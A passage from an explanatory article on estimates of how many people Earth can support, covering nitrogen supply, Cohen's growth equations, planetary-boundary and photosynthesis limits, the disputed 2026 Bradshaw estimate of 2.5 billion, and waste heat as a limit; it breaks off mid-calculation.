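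In the formula N = S × e ÷ d, the Haber–Bosch process raised S, the supply. Smil's figures indicate that the other two terms also left room for a larger population. In the mid-1990s the world's crops received about 170 million tonnes of nitrogen from all sources, and about 21 million reached people as food, an efficiency of 12%. Pasture and fish brought the total to 25 million tonnes, or 75 grams of protein a day for each of 5.7 billion people. The United Nations' standard is 0.75 grams of good-quality protein a day per kilogram of body weight, or 45 grams for an adult weighing 60 kilograms. If shared out exactly according to need, the same nitrogen would have been enough for 9.5 billion people.

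### Cohen's equations

Joel Cohen's 1995 equations describe how a growing population can itself raise the limit, as Haber, Bosch and millions of farmers did:

dP/dt = rP(K − P)

dK/dt = c dP/dt

P is the population and K the carrying capacity at time t. The equation for P is the logistic equation without the division by K, so r now measures growth per unit of spare capacity, K − P. In the equation for K, capacity rises by c people for every person added. Cohen named c after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French philosopher who expected human ingenuity to overcome the problems of a growing population. Teachers at Grinnell College illustrate a value of c above 1 with doctors who cure more patients by working together. A negative c means that each new person uses up resources that others were living on.

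Suppose that the population starts at P₀ and capacity at K₀. Since K moves by c for each unit of P, K = K₀ + c(P − P₀), and the spare capacity is

K − P = (K₀ − P₀) + (c − 1)(P − P₀)

If c = 1, the last term is zero and the spare capacity stays constant. Then dP/dt = r(K₀ − P₀)P, so the population grows exponentially at a constant rate.

If c is above 1, spare capacity widens as the population grows, so the growth rate keeps rising. For example, if there are 1 billion people, capacity for 1.1 billion and c = 1.5, spare capacity grows from 0.1 billion to 0.6 billion by the time the population reaches 2 billion, and the growth rate is then six times as high. In the equations, such a population becomes infinite at a definite date, as it does in von Foerster's curve.

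If c is below 1, the gap closes and the population stops growing at P₀ + (K₀ − P₀)/(1 − c). From the same starting point, it levels off at 1.2 billion if c is 0.5, at 2 billion if c is 0.9 and at 11 billion if c is 0.99.

No constant c matches history, because the world's growth rate climbed for centuries and then began to fall around 1970. Cohen therefore let c shrink as the population grows, setting c = L/P, where L is a constant. When the population is smaller than L, an additional person adds more than one person's worth of capacity, and when it is larger, less. The equation for capacity becomes dK/dt = (L/P) dP/dt. Since (1/P) dP/dt is the rate of change of ln P, integrating gives

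K = K₀ + L ln(P/P₀)

Miller, in *Population growth and the earth's human carrying capacity*, a worksheet for mathematics students, uses Cohen's values, in billions: P₀ = 0.252 for the beginning of the first century, K₀ = 0.252789 and L = 3.7. Putting successive populations into the formula gives these capacities:

| Population (billions) | Capacity (billions) | Spare capacity (billions) |
|---|---|---|
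| 0.252 | 0.253 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 3.7 | 10.2 | 6.5 |
| 8.3 | 13.2 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 14.5 | 2.5 |
| 15.5 | 15.5 | 0 |

With L at 3.7 billion, growth ends at a population of 15.5 billion. Each doubling of the population adds the same 2.6 billion to capacity (3.7 × ln 2) but twice as many people as the doubling before, so the population must eventually reach capacity. A larger L only postpones this. With L at 7.4 billion, growth ends at about 37 billion.

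Spare capacity and the growth rate are greatest when P equals L. The world's growth rate peaked between 1965 and 1970, when the population was between 3.3 and 3.7 billion, which is presumably why Cohen set L at 3.7 billion. But birth rates began to fall then largely because people chose to have smaller families as they grew richer and could get contraceptives. Cohen's equations leave out this choice, and the population grows whenever there is room. If lack of room did not slow growth, then 3.7 billion is weak evidence of how far cooperation and invention can raise capacity.

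Capacity in this version also cannot fall once the population has raised it, as the anthropologist Aaron Stutz pointed out in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* (PLOS ONE, 2014). He tried many values of L and measured how closely each matched population estimates from 1750 to 2012. The best matches had L in the tens of billions, and one of them projected 59 billion people in 2100 and 286 billion by 2500.

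Stutz then subtracted a term for consumption from c. The term grows faster than the population and represents depleted resources and the roads, storage and transport that large populations need. At high populations c becomes negative, so each additional person lowers the carrying capacity. This version matches the historical record about as well as the first, and it can also follow the United Nations' projections of slowing growth in this century. Stutz adjusted the parameters to bring it closer to those projections, so the match is not independent evidence for the model. Like Pearl's curve and von Foerster's, the two versions fit the past but project different futures, with populations in 2100 that differ by tens of billions.

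### Capacity borrowed from stocks

The Canadian ecologist William Rees, who helped to devise the ecological footprint, argued in *Revisiting Carrying Capacity* (1996) that technology often only speeds up the use of a stock of resources instead of raising carrying capacity. Trawlers with electronic fish-finders land more fish for some years but leave fewer to breed. Intensive farming gets more from a field but depletes the soil and groundwater sooner. These gains are temporary, and the long-run capacity may end up lower than it was before the improvement.

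Crookes had made the same complaint about Chilean nitrate, and later writers made it about fossil fuel. The economist Kenneth Boulding called fossil fuel "a capital stock of stored-up sunshine" (quoted on the blog Global Change Musings, 2017).

Richerson and Boyd's model in *Homage to Malthus, Ricardo, and Boserup* accommodates both sides of this dispute. Carrying capacity in the model rises with technology, falls with current pollution and overuse, and depends on a stock of slowly renewing resources. People draw down the stock as they grow more numerous and richer, while technology adds to it by letting them use leaner ores, recycle waste or find substitutes. Growth can continue if technology adds to the usable stock at least as fast as people deplete it. If technology falls behind but the stock was large to begin with, the economy grows for a long time and then has to shrink. Richerson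 and Boyd would like optimists and pessimists to argue about the sizes of these effects, without leaving out the inconvenient ones.

The optimists have the stronger case on nitrogen supply. The air holds far more nitrogen than anyone could use, and manufacturers use fossil fuel to process it only because gas and coal are the cheapest sources of hydrogen. They can also get hydrogen from water with electricity. Making all of today's 115 million tonnes that way would take roughly 1,400 terawatt-hours a year, less than 5% of the world's electricity. Rees's objection is stronger for phosphorus, which crops also need and for which there is no substitute. It comes from a limited number of deposits. Known reserves of phosphate rock would last about 300 years at the present rate of use, and farmers could make them last longer by recycling the phosphorus that now runs off.

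The argument that synthetic nitrogen feeds people by running down a stock is strongest for what happens after farmers spread it. *Self-fertilizing crops*, a recent review of attempts to breed cereals that fix their own nitrogen, estimates that harvested crops take up about 35% of it. The rest, some 75 million tonnes a year, washes into rivers and lakes, where it feeds algae, or escapes to the air. Part of what escapes is nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas 265 times as strong as carbon dioxide over a century. These losses run down the ability of water, air and wild ecosystems to absorb the waste.

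### Feeding people within environmental limits

*Feeding ten billion people is possible within four terrestrial planetary boundaries*, a 2020 paper by the hydrologist Dieter Gerten and his colleagues, estimates how many people farmers could feed without running down that stock. Planetary boundaries are levels of environmental pressure beyond which scientists think the risk of serious or lasting damage rises. The paper uses the four, out of nine, that farming on land affects most directly: the loss of wild species and ecosystems, the clearing of forest, the use of fresh water and the release of nitrogen. The team applied these limits place by place, using a computer model of the world's vegetation, crops and rivers.

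The researchers found that almost half of the world's food production depended on breaking at least one of the four environmental limits. If farmers kept within all four and changed nothing else, the food system could give a balanced diet of 2,355 kilocalories a day to 3.4 billion people. The figure rose to 10.2 billion when the researchers assumed that farmers moved cropland to places further from the limits and managed water and nutrients better, and that people wasted less food and ate less meat.

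Both estimates use the same limits, so the threefold difference between them comes entirely from where and how people farm and what they eat. That makes 10.2 billion the better guide to what Earth could sustain, while 3.4 billion shows how far present practice falls short of it. Neither is a hard ceiling, because planetary boundaries are set at the cautious end of a range of uncertainty, and allowing more nitrogen in rivers would raise both estimates. Climate change is not among the four limits and could lower the estimates. Reaching 10.2 billion would also require changes in places where farmers own their land and do not want to leave it.

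In its October 2025 report, the EAT-Lancet Commission, an international group of scientists who study healthy and sustainable diets, modelled the environmental effects of feeding a fixed population of 9.6 billion in 2050. It assumed that everyone would eat mostly plants, with modest amounts of fish, dairy and meat, and that yields would be higher and waste lower. Together, these changes only just brought water use and greenhouse gas emissions back within their limits, and nitrogen and phosphorus stayed above theirs.

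This is less hopeful than Gerten's result, likely in part because his team assumed cropland could be moved to wherever nitrogen would do least harm, which the world's farmers are unlikely to do. Both teams agree that diet is a large part of the answer. According to the Commission, the diets of the richest 30% of people cause more than 70% of the environmental damage from food.

In Crookes's day, a shortage of nitrogen limited harvests. Manufacturers can now make as much nitrogen fertiliser as farmers will buy, and the limit is how much nitrogen the environment can tolerate. More careful use allows larger harvests within that limit. Erisman and colleagues thought crops could use nitrogen 50% more efficiently within a century.

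### The limit set by photosynthesis

Even if crops had all the water and nutrients they could use, and pollution were ignored, sunlight would still limit the harvest. In 1967 the Dutch agronomist C. T. de Wit calculated this limit for each band of latitude from the sunlight, the number of months warm enough for growth, and the rate at which a full cover of leaves turns light into carbohydrate. He concluded that the land could support 1,022 billion people if they farmed all of it for food. With about 131 million square kilometres of ice-free land, each person would have about 130 square metres, or half a tennis court.

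De Wit's estimate fell to 146 billion people when he allowed each person 750 square metres for towns and recreation as well as land for food.

Siegfried Franck and colleagues, also at Potsdam, repeated the exercise in 2011 with the same kind of vegetation model that Gerten's team later used. *Harvesting the sun* first estimated that the crops grown in 2005 supplied enough energy for 11.4 billion people. The researchers then simulated planting the most productive crop in each square of a global grid. In the model, farming all the land would feed 282 billion people. Sparing the tropical rainforests and the northern evergreen forests reduced this to 150 billion, and adding only the world's pasture to today's cropland gave 96 billion. The researchers warned that people in these scenarios would do little more than stay alive.

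Their highest figure is less than a third of de Wit's, because real crops in real climates fall well short of an ideal cover of leaves. Yet the difference shrinks once people want room to live. If A is the land area, f the farmland each person needs and h the land each person uses for everything else, then the population is

N = A ÷ (f + h)

Franck's 282 billion implies that f is about 465 square metres, compared with de Wit's 130. Putting each value into the formula, with de Wit's allowance of 750 square metres and then with twice as much, gives these populations, in billions:

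| Land per person for other uses | De Wit's crops | Franck's crops | Food without farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,022 | 282 | No limit from land |
| 750 square metres | 149 | 108 | 175 |
| 1,500 square metres | 80 | 67 | 87 |

Better crops can reduce f towards zero but cannot reduce h, so they cannot raise N above A ÷ h. Franck's team also noted that once people use land for other things, there is a maximum population that no gain in farm productivity can raise. This limit is still conditional, because people can build upwards or live on the sea. A population of 282 billion would need about 740 million tonnes of nitrogen in its food each year. If only about 17 tonnes reached people for every 100 tonnes spread as fertiliser, as in 2005, farmers would have to spread nearly forty times as much as they do now.

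Some food can now be made without farmland. Certain bacteria grow in tanks on hydrogen, carbon dioxide and ammonia, without light, and in 2024 the Finnish company Solar Foods opened a factory that makes a protein powder from them. The bacteria still need fixed nitrogen, so the Haber–Bosch process is still needed, but the hydrogen and ammonia stay inside the tank and very little runs off into rivers.

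A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day uses energy at an average rate of 116 watts. If a factory that grows bacteria for protein powder turned a fifth of its electricity into food energy, feeding one person would take 580 watts. Feeding 10 billion people would take 5.8 terawatts, about two-thirds more electricity than the world now generates. Bacteria are unlikely to replace wheat soon, because that much electricity would be expensive and people cannot live on protein powder alone.

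Photosynthesis would no longer be a limit, though. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would feed one person from about 16 square metres, compared with 130 for de Wit's ideal crops. Covering all the land with them would feed some 8,000 billion people, and nuclear power would need hardly any land. Long before the population reached that size, heat from the power people used would warm the planet, and Earth's ability to shed heat would become the limit.

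## The 2026 estimate of 2.5 billion people and the dispute over it

On 27 March 2026 the journal *Environmental Research Letters* published an estimate that Earth can sustainably support about 2.5 billion people, less than a third of the 8.3 billion now alive. In *Global human population has surpassed Earth’s sustainable carrying capacity*, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) based their estimate on the history of population, whereas most earlier estimators had divided the supply of a resource by the need per person. They hoped to avoid the assumptions that had made the estimates in the 2004 meta-analysis vary widely.

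Corey Bradshaw is an ecologist at Flinders University in Adelaide. His co-authors included Mathis Wackernagel, who devised the ecological footprint with William Rees, and the late Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* in 1968. Population Matters, a British charity that campaigns for a smaller population, supported parts of the project, according to Flinders University's *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026). The data and code are public.

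### Growth rate against population

Bradshaw and his colleagues calculated the growth rate for each year from 1800 to 2023 as

r = ln(Nₜ₊₁ ÷ Nₜ)

where Nₜ is the population in year t. When growth is slow, r is almost the same as the ordinary percentage rate, so an r of 0.011 means growth of about 1.1% a year. They then plotted r against N.

A population that follows the logistic equation makes a straight line on this plot. Write r_m for the unconstrained growth rate of a small population. Dividing dN/dt = r_m N(1 − N/K) by N leaves the growth rate on its own:

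r = r_m − (r_m ÷ K) × N

The line starts at r_m when the population is close to zero and falls to zero growth when N equals K. Fisheries biologists use a year-by-year version, called the Ricker model, to estimate K from fish counts without knowing what limits the population.

Human numbers do not follow one such line. Between 1800 and 1949, the growth rate rose by about 0.4 percentage points for each extra billion people. Ecologists call this facilitation, and the researchers attribute it to inventions, better living conditions and fossil fuel. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.488, so the line accounts for about half of the variation in r. Wars, famines and epidemics explain some of the rest. When the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times with random errors of up to 5% in the old population figures, the growth rate still rose with population, but the slope was at least twice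 as steep.

Growth jumped in the 1950s without any clear relation to the size of the population. From 1962 it fell almost in a straight line, by about 0.24 percentage points for each extra billion people, with an R² of 0.952. The middle of the fitted range is roughly

r = 0.0288 − 0.0024N

with N in billions. The formula gives 2.1% a year at 3.2 billion people and 0.9% at 8.1 billion, close to the actual rates in 1963 and 2023. It reaches zero at 12 billion. Allowing for uncertainty in the line, the researchers put the maximum between 11.66 and 12.40 billion.

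The figure of 12 billion is a forecast of the population at which births would equal deaths if the trend since 1962 continued, although ScienceAlert's *Earth's Population Has Surpassed The Planet's Capacity, Study Finds* described it as the "absolute maximum" carrying capacity. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish it from the number of people Earth could sustain, because they think the population is growing towards it by running down stocks of natural resources.

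The forecast's dates don't match its own trend line. The researchers expect the population to reach its maximum between 2067 and 2076 (one of their captions has 2065 to 2074). But growth along their line slows as the population nears 12 billion, so the last billion takes longest. Starting from 8.1 billion people in 2023, the line gives 10.7 billion in 2070 and 11.4 billion in 2100. They may have extended the fall in the growth rate, r, against calendar years, which does reach zero around 2070. But a population whose growth slowed on that schedule would stop at about 10 billion.

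A falling growth rate does not have to lead to a maximum population either. If the world had added exactly 70 million people every year since 1963, the growth rate would have fallen from 2.2% at 3.2 billion people to 0.9% at 8.1 billion, much as it did, yet a population that kept growing this way would never reach a maximum. The actual yearly addition rose to about 90 million around 1990 and then fell to about 70 million. That rise and fall is better evidence that growth is tapering off than the high R² is.

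Other curves fitted to the same history give different results. In *Footprints to singularity* (2021), Bystroff fitted an equation to population figures up to 1970 and predicted that world population would peak within ten years. Cohen's equations end at a population of 15.5 billion.

### Where the 2.5 billion comes from

The lower figure of 2.5 billion cannot come from extending the line for 1800 to 1949. That line slopes upwards, so a population that followed it would, like von Foerster's, become infinite around 2050. In their abstract the researchers describe 2.5 billion as a prediction from the model fitted to those years, but in their methods they define it as the population when r was highest between 1800 and 1949.

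They date that peak to 1929–30, when r was 0.011, and give the population as about 2.47 billion. But the world had about 2.1 billion people in 1930 and did not reach 2.47 billion until just before 1950. Taken literally, the definition gives a sustainable capacity of 2.1 billion. The accepted manuscript, *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (2026), contains the same mismatch.

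The choice of years makes a bigger difference to the estimate. Growth peaked in 1962–63, when there were 3.2 billion people, at about twice the 1930 rate. The researchers exclude that peak because it falls outside the period in which growth rose steadily with population. If they had used the highest growth rate on record, their estimate of sustainable capacity would have been 3.2 billion.

The researchers also give no reason why population growth should peak at the population the planet can sustain. Growth depends on how far births exceed deaths, whereas sustainable capacity depends on how fast soil, forests, fisheries and the atmosphere recover from use. If reliable contraception had spread around 1900, growth would probably have peaked earlier and at a smaller population, and the method would have given a lower capacity for a planet with the same soil and water.

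In support, they say that 2.47 billion is "remarkably close" to the 3.3 billion people that the economist Partha Dasgupta and two colleagues estimated in 2023 could live in economic comfort, although 3.3 billion is a third larger.

### The footprint calculation

The researchers also reached a figure near 2.5 billion by another method that is easier to defend. Footprint accountants estimate humanity's footprint, the land and sea that its consumption and waste require, and divide it by biocapacity, which is what the world's cropland, pasture, forest, fishing grounds and built-up land can provide in a year. The result is the number of Earths in use. By these accounts, the world passed one Earth in 1970 and now uses about 1.7.

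To find a population that would not run down stocks, the researchers kept consumption per person as it is now and scaled the number of people:

sustainable population = current population × target Earths ÷ Earths now in use

With 8 billion people and a target of half an Earth, this is 8 × 0.5 ÷ 1.7 = 2.35 billion. Other targets give the following results:

| Target | Times too many people now | Sustainable population |
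|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Earths | 3.4 | 2.35 billion |
| 0.6 Earths | 2.8 | 2.82 billion |
| 0.7 Earths | 2.4 | 3.29 billion |
| 1 Earth | 1.7 | 4.71 billion |

A target below one Earth leaves room for other species and a margin for error, but how much room to leave is a matter of judgement. A target of half an Earth gives a population close to the 2.47 billion estimated from growth rates, and a target of 0.7 Earths matches Dasgupta's 3.3 billion. Dasgupta's team also used footprint accounts, so their figure is not a separate confirmation.

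The same formula applies to other proposals. Tucker's *We know how many people the earth can support* (2020) put the limit at 3 billion "modern industrialized humans", who would use 0.64 Earths at today's average consumption. In August 2026, Российская газета's *Ученые заявили о необходимости сократить население Земли вдвое* (2026) reported on a newer study's proposal to reduce the population by at least half, to about 4 billion people, who would use 0.85 Earths at the same consumption.

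The estimate of 2.35 billion assumes the current footprint of 1.7 Earths as well as the target. About 60% of that footprint is the forest that would be needed to absorb carbon dioxide, so its size depends on how people produce energy. If they got the same energy from sources that emitted no carbon and took up little land, the footprint would drop to about 0.7 Earths. Half an Earth would then support nearly 6 billion people, and a whole Earth nearly 12 billion. The limit of 2.35 billion is therefore conditional, and it depends most on the use of fossil fuel.

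### Haubrock's criticisms and the replies

In July 2026 the journal published a comment by the ecologist Phillip Haubrock, who made seven criticisms, and the surviving authors' answer, *Reply to comment* (2026). They called his arguments straw men but conceded more than their tone suggests.

Haubrock's main objection was that demographers can already explain why growth slowed. In the demographic transition, which most countries have entered or completed, death rates fall first and birth rates follow. Growth speeds up while the gap between them widens and slows as it closes. Such a slowdown does not mean that a population has passed its carrying capacity.

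Bradshaw and colleagues replied that the demographic transition describes a pattern without explaining it, and that demographers based it on western Europe's particular history. They pointed to the Indian state of Kerala, where the average had fallen to 1.8 children per woman by 1991 although incomes were modest. In Saudi Arabia, which was far richer, it averaged 5.8 between 1980 and 2000. These cases show that wealth alone does not lower fertility. But Bradshaw and colleagues attribute Kerala's low fertility to schooling, public health services and greater power for women, none of which is a shortage, so the example supports Haubrock's argument.

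In the same passage, the authors deny having inferred from the decline in r that capacity is exceeded. They say their main result is the abrupt change from rising to falling growth, which still needs an explanation. That claim is reasonable, but much weaker than the one in the paper's title.

Haubrock also doubted that a logistic model suits humans, whose circumstances keep changing. The authors replied that such models are meant to summarise the net relation between population growth and population size, whatever its causes, and that new technology or a changed climate could break that relation. This defends the model as a description of the past 60 years, but extending the line to 12 billion means assuming that the relation will hold.

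The authors answered his objection to using world population as a stand-in for crowding partly on practical grounds, noting that many countries, especially in sub-Saharan Africa, lack reliable counts for smaller areas. They added that trade spreads local shortages around the world, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up food prices in 2022, and that growth has begun to fall in every region.

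Haubrock's point about shared trends is the most damaging statistically. Two quantities that both rise steadily will correlate whether or not one affects the other. The paper reports that population since 1962 tracks global temperature with an R² above 0.9, and that it predicts temperature, emissions and footprint better than energy use per person. The authors accepted that these correlations do not prove causation, and called them corroboration. They considered the main regression safer, because a growth rate tends to drift less than a population. Between 1962 and 2023, though, the growth rate also had a strong trend. Population rose almost evenly, so a graph of the growth rate against population looks nearly the same as a graph of the growth rate against the date. Anything else that rose steadily, such as the number of girls in secondary school, would probably fit about as well.

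Another criticism was that a "sustainable" capacity depends on values. The authors agreed, since somebody has to choose the acceptable consumption, risk and state of nature. They also argued that the choice between 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 Earths makes no difference, because there are too many people under each target. The choice doesn't change that conclusion, but the population allowed varies by almost a billion across the three targets.

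Haubrock thought the paper favoured population over technology and institutions as an explanation. The authors replied that researchers neglect population, citing a count of 13,869 modelling studies built around technology, compared with 1,369 of a type that explicitly includes population. They added that they put population first because their question was about population, and that they were not prescribing any policy.

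Finally, Haubrock said that the title overstated the evidence. The authors replied that it refers to sustainable capacity, "not a fixed biophysical ceiling", and that demand has to stay within what nature can regenerate. On that reading, the title rests on the footprint accounts and does not depend on the regression that fills most of the paper. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, the code for the analysis has a more modest title, *Global human population ended self-facilitation in the 1950s*, which does not mention carrying capacity and fits the evidence better.

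### Whether falling births can reveal a limit

The dispute over the demographic transition raises the more general question of whether a graph of growth rates could show a shortage of resources if there was one.

For many wild animals, the population at which growth stops is a fair estimate of how many the habitat can feed. When deer crowd a forest, for example, they eat the best plants, fawns starve, and females bear fewer young. The growth rate falls because food is short, and the method depends on that link. Bradshaw's *Density-feedback simulations* provides computer code that tests whether models of this kind can recover a known effect of crowding. In the simulated populations, crowding lowered survival.

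Among humans, by contrast, survival improved while population growth slowed. The world had roughly 37 births and 15 deaths per 1,000 people in 1963, and 17 births and 8 deaths in 2023, so growth fell from about 22 per 1,000 to 9. The whole slowdown came from falling births. If births had stayed at 37 while deaths fell to 8, growth would have risen to 29. Over the same years, life expectancy rose from about 50 to 73, and farmers increased the food supply per person by about a third.

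Scarcity can also reduce births, so this does not settle the question. *Pathways of Density Dependence and Natural Selection in Modern Humans* describes five ways a larger population can lead to fewer births or more deaths, some of which ecologists do not usually count. Couples may have fewer children because homes are expensive, jobs are hard to get or cities feel crowded. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a 2002 study by the demographer Wolfgang Lutz and others, which found that countries with more people per hectare of farmland tended to have lower fertility. They also suggest that pollution may be making some people less fertile.

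These are real possibilities, but they do not help to estimate a sustainable capacity. High rents in Seoul may persuade couples to have one child, but they do not measure the state of fisheries or the climate. People might also respond to crowding long before or long after any resource ran short.

The regional results test the method more directly. The researchers extended the falling line for each of seven regions and got limits that add up to between 10.9 and 14.9 billion, close to the figure for the whole world, which they take as support. But the limit for sub-Saharan Africa is 3.2 to 5.2 billion, while that for Europe and North America together is 1.0 to 1.5 billion, even though Europe and North America have about twice as much cropland and are far richer. This difference fits a method that measures how recently birth rates began to fall better than one that measures resources. Growth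 in sub-Saharan Africa began to slow only around 2010, so the line there has barely begun to fall.

The researchers also write that modern humans have "essentially eradicated the limiting feedback from resource depletion" by using fossil fuel. If that is so, depletion cannot be detected from the growth rate, because a population using its resources sustainably and one rapidly using up its soil could have the same births and deaths.

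Better evidence of a limit would be failing harvests followed by less food per person, or rising deaths among children in places where harvests had failed. The researchers note that undernutrition rose by about 30% between 2017 and 2021. That is worrying, but those years included the pandemic, and a few bad years are not enough to distinguish an environmental limit from a disrupted economy.

### Judging capacity by how people live now

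The case for a low figure does not need growth rates. Cafaro (2026), in *A new definition of global overpopulation, explained and applied*, argues for it from the state of the environment and the record of human behaviour. Philip Cafaro, a philosopher at Colorado State University, begins with a formula that Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren proposed in the early 1970s:

I = P × A × T

In the formula I = P × A × T, I is environmental impact, P is population, A is affluence (consumption per person), and T is the damage technology does per unit of consumption. Measured by ecological footprint, the impact of 8 billion people is now 1.7 Earths. Reducing it to one Earth would require cutting P by 41%, A × T by 41%, or both by 23%. The formula gives no reason to prefer any of these. Estimating a sustainable P therefore requires assumptions about A and T.

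Cafaro holds affluence and technology at present levels. Some authors instead assume greener farming, clean energy and less meat, and he objects to this for two reasons. Scientists have abundant evidence of how eight billion people affect the planet as they live now, but can only guess at their effects in a reformed world. The reforms would also require a willingness to limit consumption and control technology that, he argues, humanity has never shown across whole societies. Governments everywhere try to raise affluence, and new technology has increased the total use of energy and materials for two and a half centuries.

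An early critic told Cafaro that people would resist a smaller population just as strongly. He replied that population has the best record of the three factors. Fertility has fallen in almost every country over the past century, and most people now live where it is below replacement level. Most couples choose small families when they can get contraception.

He then proposes defining the world as overpopulated if people are degrading ecosystems in ways that could seriously harm present and future generations, or are threatening to cause a mass extinction. An unprecedentedly large population must also be part of the cause, and a smaller one must make it significantly more likely that people avoid the harm. He finds that climate change and the loss of species both meet these conditions. The last condition requires only a greater likelihood because he concedes that nobody can prove that solving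 either problem requires fewer people.

This argument is stronger than the regression because it identifies the damage directly, although it yields no number. Cafaro thinks that eight, ten or twelve billion people would almost surely be too many at current affluence, but his test is only whether a smaller population would improve the odds, which does not determine how much smaller it should be.

His claim about restraint is too sweeping. Cafaro himself reports that people are reducing their damage to the ozone layer. They did this by replacing the chemicals responsible in nearly every country, while the population grew by billions. He also notes that many rich countries have lowered their carbon emissions per person, some by enough to lower their total emissions. In his favour, the ozone problem was unusually easy to solve because a few manufacturers made the chemicals and had affordable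 substitutes, and global carbon emissions have kept rising.

A bigger difficulty is that population changes slowly. If the world's population started falling by 1% a year tomorrow, it would take about 120 years to go from 8.3 billion to 2.5 billion. The estimate would be based on the technology of 2026, but the smaller population would live with whatever technology exists in the 2140s. Present technology is therefore a poor basis for choosing a population for the next century, though it is a sensible one for judging the damage people are doing this decade.

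Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, argues that sustainability ultimately depends on policy. Ageing, shrinking societies may have less money and political will to cut emissions, and younger people tend to care more about the environment. Cafaro cites a 2012 study in which following the United Nations' low population projection instead of its medium one provided 40% of the emission cuts needed to keep warming below 2°C. The two positions are compatible if a smaller population helps over a century but does little in the next few decades, which will determine much of the warming.

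### Whether capacity is rising or falling

Ted Nordhaus rejects the whole approach. He co-founded the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research organisation that favours technological answers to environmental problems. His 2018 essay, which the blog Socialism Or Your Money Back reposted as *there is no fixed carrying capacity* (2018), responded to researchers who had warned that giving everyone a highly satisfying life would breach the planet's limits. He called the idea of a fixed capacity "deeply ahistorical", arguing that people have repeatedly remade the land to support larger populations, so a limit calculated from the methods of one period does not apply to the next.

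The environmental writer Richard Heinberg answered him in Undark's *Ted Nordhaus Is Wrong*. Heinberg agreed that capacity is not fixed, but argued that overuse is lowering it. In his view, industrial societies expanded capacity temporarily by burning fossil fuel and by harvesting forests, fish and soil faster than they recover. Rees had made a similar argument about technology in general. Heinberg cited the footprint accounts, according to which humanity was then using 60% more than Earth can regenerate.

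They also disagreed about growth. Nordhaus had written that each step of economic growth in rich countries was using less energy and material than the one before. Heinberg replied that most of this apparent saving comes from accounting errors, and that bringing everyone up to American levels of energy use would nearly quadruple the world's consumption, even with better efficiency.

Heinberg is right that capacity can fall, as it does in Cohen's example of the eroding field. But the accounts he cites show that the planet's total biocapacity has risen by roughly a fifth since 1961, mainly because farmers get more from each hectare. Biocapacity per person has fallen because the population has more than doubled. The accounts are also a poor guide to the future, because they count this year's harvest in full even if farmers drained an aquifer to produce it. Neither writer establishes whether gains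 in yield have outpaced such losses, which depends on the condition of particular soils, aquifers and fisheries.

Nordhaus and Heinberg were partly arguing about different things. Nordhaus asks whether any one number can limit human population across all of history, and he is right that none of the published ones can. His argument does not show that present methods can continue, or that somebody will find better ones in time. Heinberg asks whether people can keep living as they do now without using up the resources they depend on. The evidence on climate and fresh water supports his answer that they cannot, but it does not imply a permanent maximum population. Bradshaw's footprint calculation gives a numerical answer to Heinberg's question for one level of consumption and one choice of target.

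The dispute is heated partly because people fear how governments might use an estimate. A colonial administration in Northern Rhodesia moved tens of thousands of people on the basis of one. The climate scientist Michael Mann and the historian Naomi Oreskes, who both want a smaller population, have insisted that reducing it needs no coercion, but Breakthrough Institute's *Correction, Coercion, or Collapse* treats their insistence as grounds for suspicion. Whether a limit exists is a separate question from how people should respond to it, and Cafaro proposes only contraception and education.

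Cafaro asks whether fewer people would make it easier to avoid serious harm now, given how people actually behave. Anyone deciding this year whether to fund family planning needs an answer to that. Cafaro calls questions about population in the distant future "highly speculative and essentially unknowable", including whether vertical farms, nuclear fusion and space colonies will support 100 billion people in a few thousand years.

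## Waste heat as a limit on Earth's population

Cheap energy would loosen most of the limits on how many people Earth can feed and supply. People could use it to make fertiliser and protein, desalinate seawater, and extract aluminium from clay and magnesium from seawater. Clay and seawater are both unlikely to run out. If energy is plentiful, for example from nuclear fusion, the most likely limit on population is heat, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it to space.

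### Earth's heat balance

Nearly all the energy people use soon warms their surroundings. A train turns electricity into motion, and friction turns the motion into heat. The walls of a room absorb the light of its lamps and grow slightly warmer, and people turn food into body heat. A little energy stays stored in materials such as aluminium or escapes into space as light and radio waves. An efficient machine does the same job with less energy, but the energy it uses still becomes heat.

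Space is almost empty, so Earth cannot lose heat by touching something cooler. It can only radiate it away as infrared light. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, a study of how long industrial civilisations could last on planets like Earth, give the balance for an average square metre of the surface:

S(1 − A) ÷ 4 + Q = τσT⁴

The left side is the heat coming in. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3. Dividing by 4 spreads the light falling on the planet's disc over the whole sphere. Q is the heat people release. The right side is the heat going out, which rises with the fourth power of the surface temperature T, measured from absolute zero. σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and τ is the fraction of the surface's radiation that in effect escapes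 past the greenhouse gases. Sunlight supplies 238 watts per square metre. A surface at today's average of 288 kelvin (15°C) gives off 390, so τ is about 0.61.

Waste heat is still tiny and hardly matters except in large cities, where it already warms the air noticeably. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, which is a steady 20 terawatts, or 2.4 kilowatts for each of 8.3 billion people. Spread over the Earth's whole surface, it comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times as much.

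### What one degree of warming allows

In the equation above, it takes about 3.3 watts per square metre to warm the planet by one degree. But the equation holds τ and A fixed, and in reality both would change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea. Climate scientists expect a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps a little under 4 watts per square metre, to warm the planet by about 3 degrees in the long run, and probably by between 2.5 and 4. That makes about 1.3 watts per square metre for each degree, with a likely range of 1.0 to 1.6. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central figure in 2021 was about 1.2.

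Earth's surface is 510 trillion square metres, so at 1.2 watts per square metre, one degree of warming allows people to release about 6 × 10¹⁴ watts. This is 30 times what they release now. Dividing it by the heat released per person gives a population:

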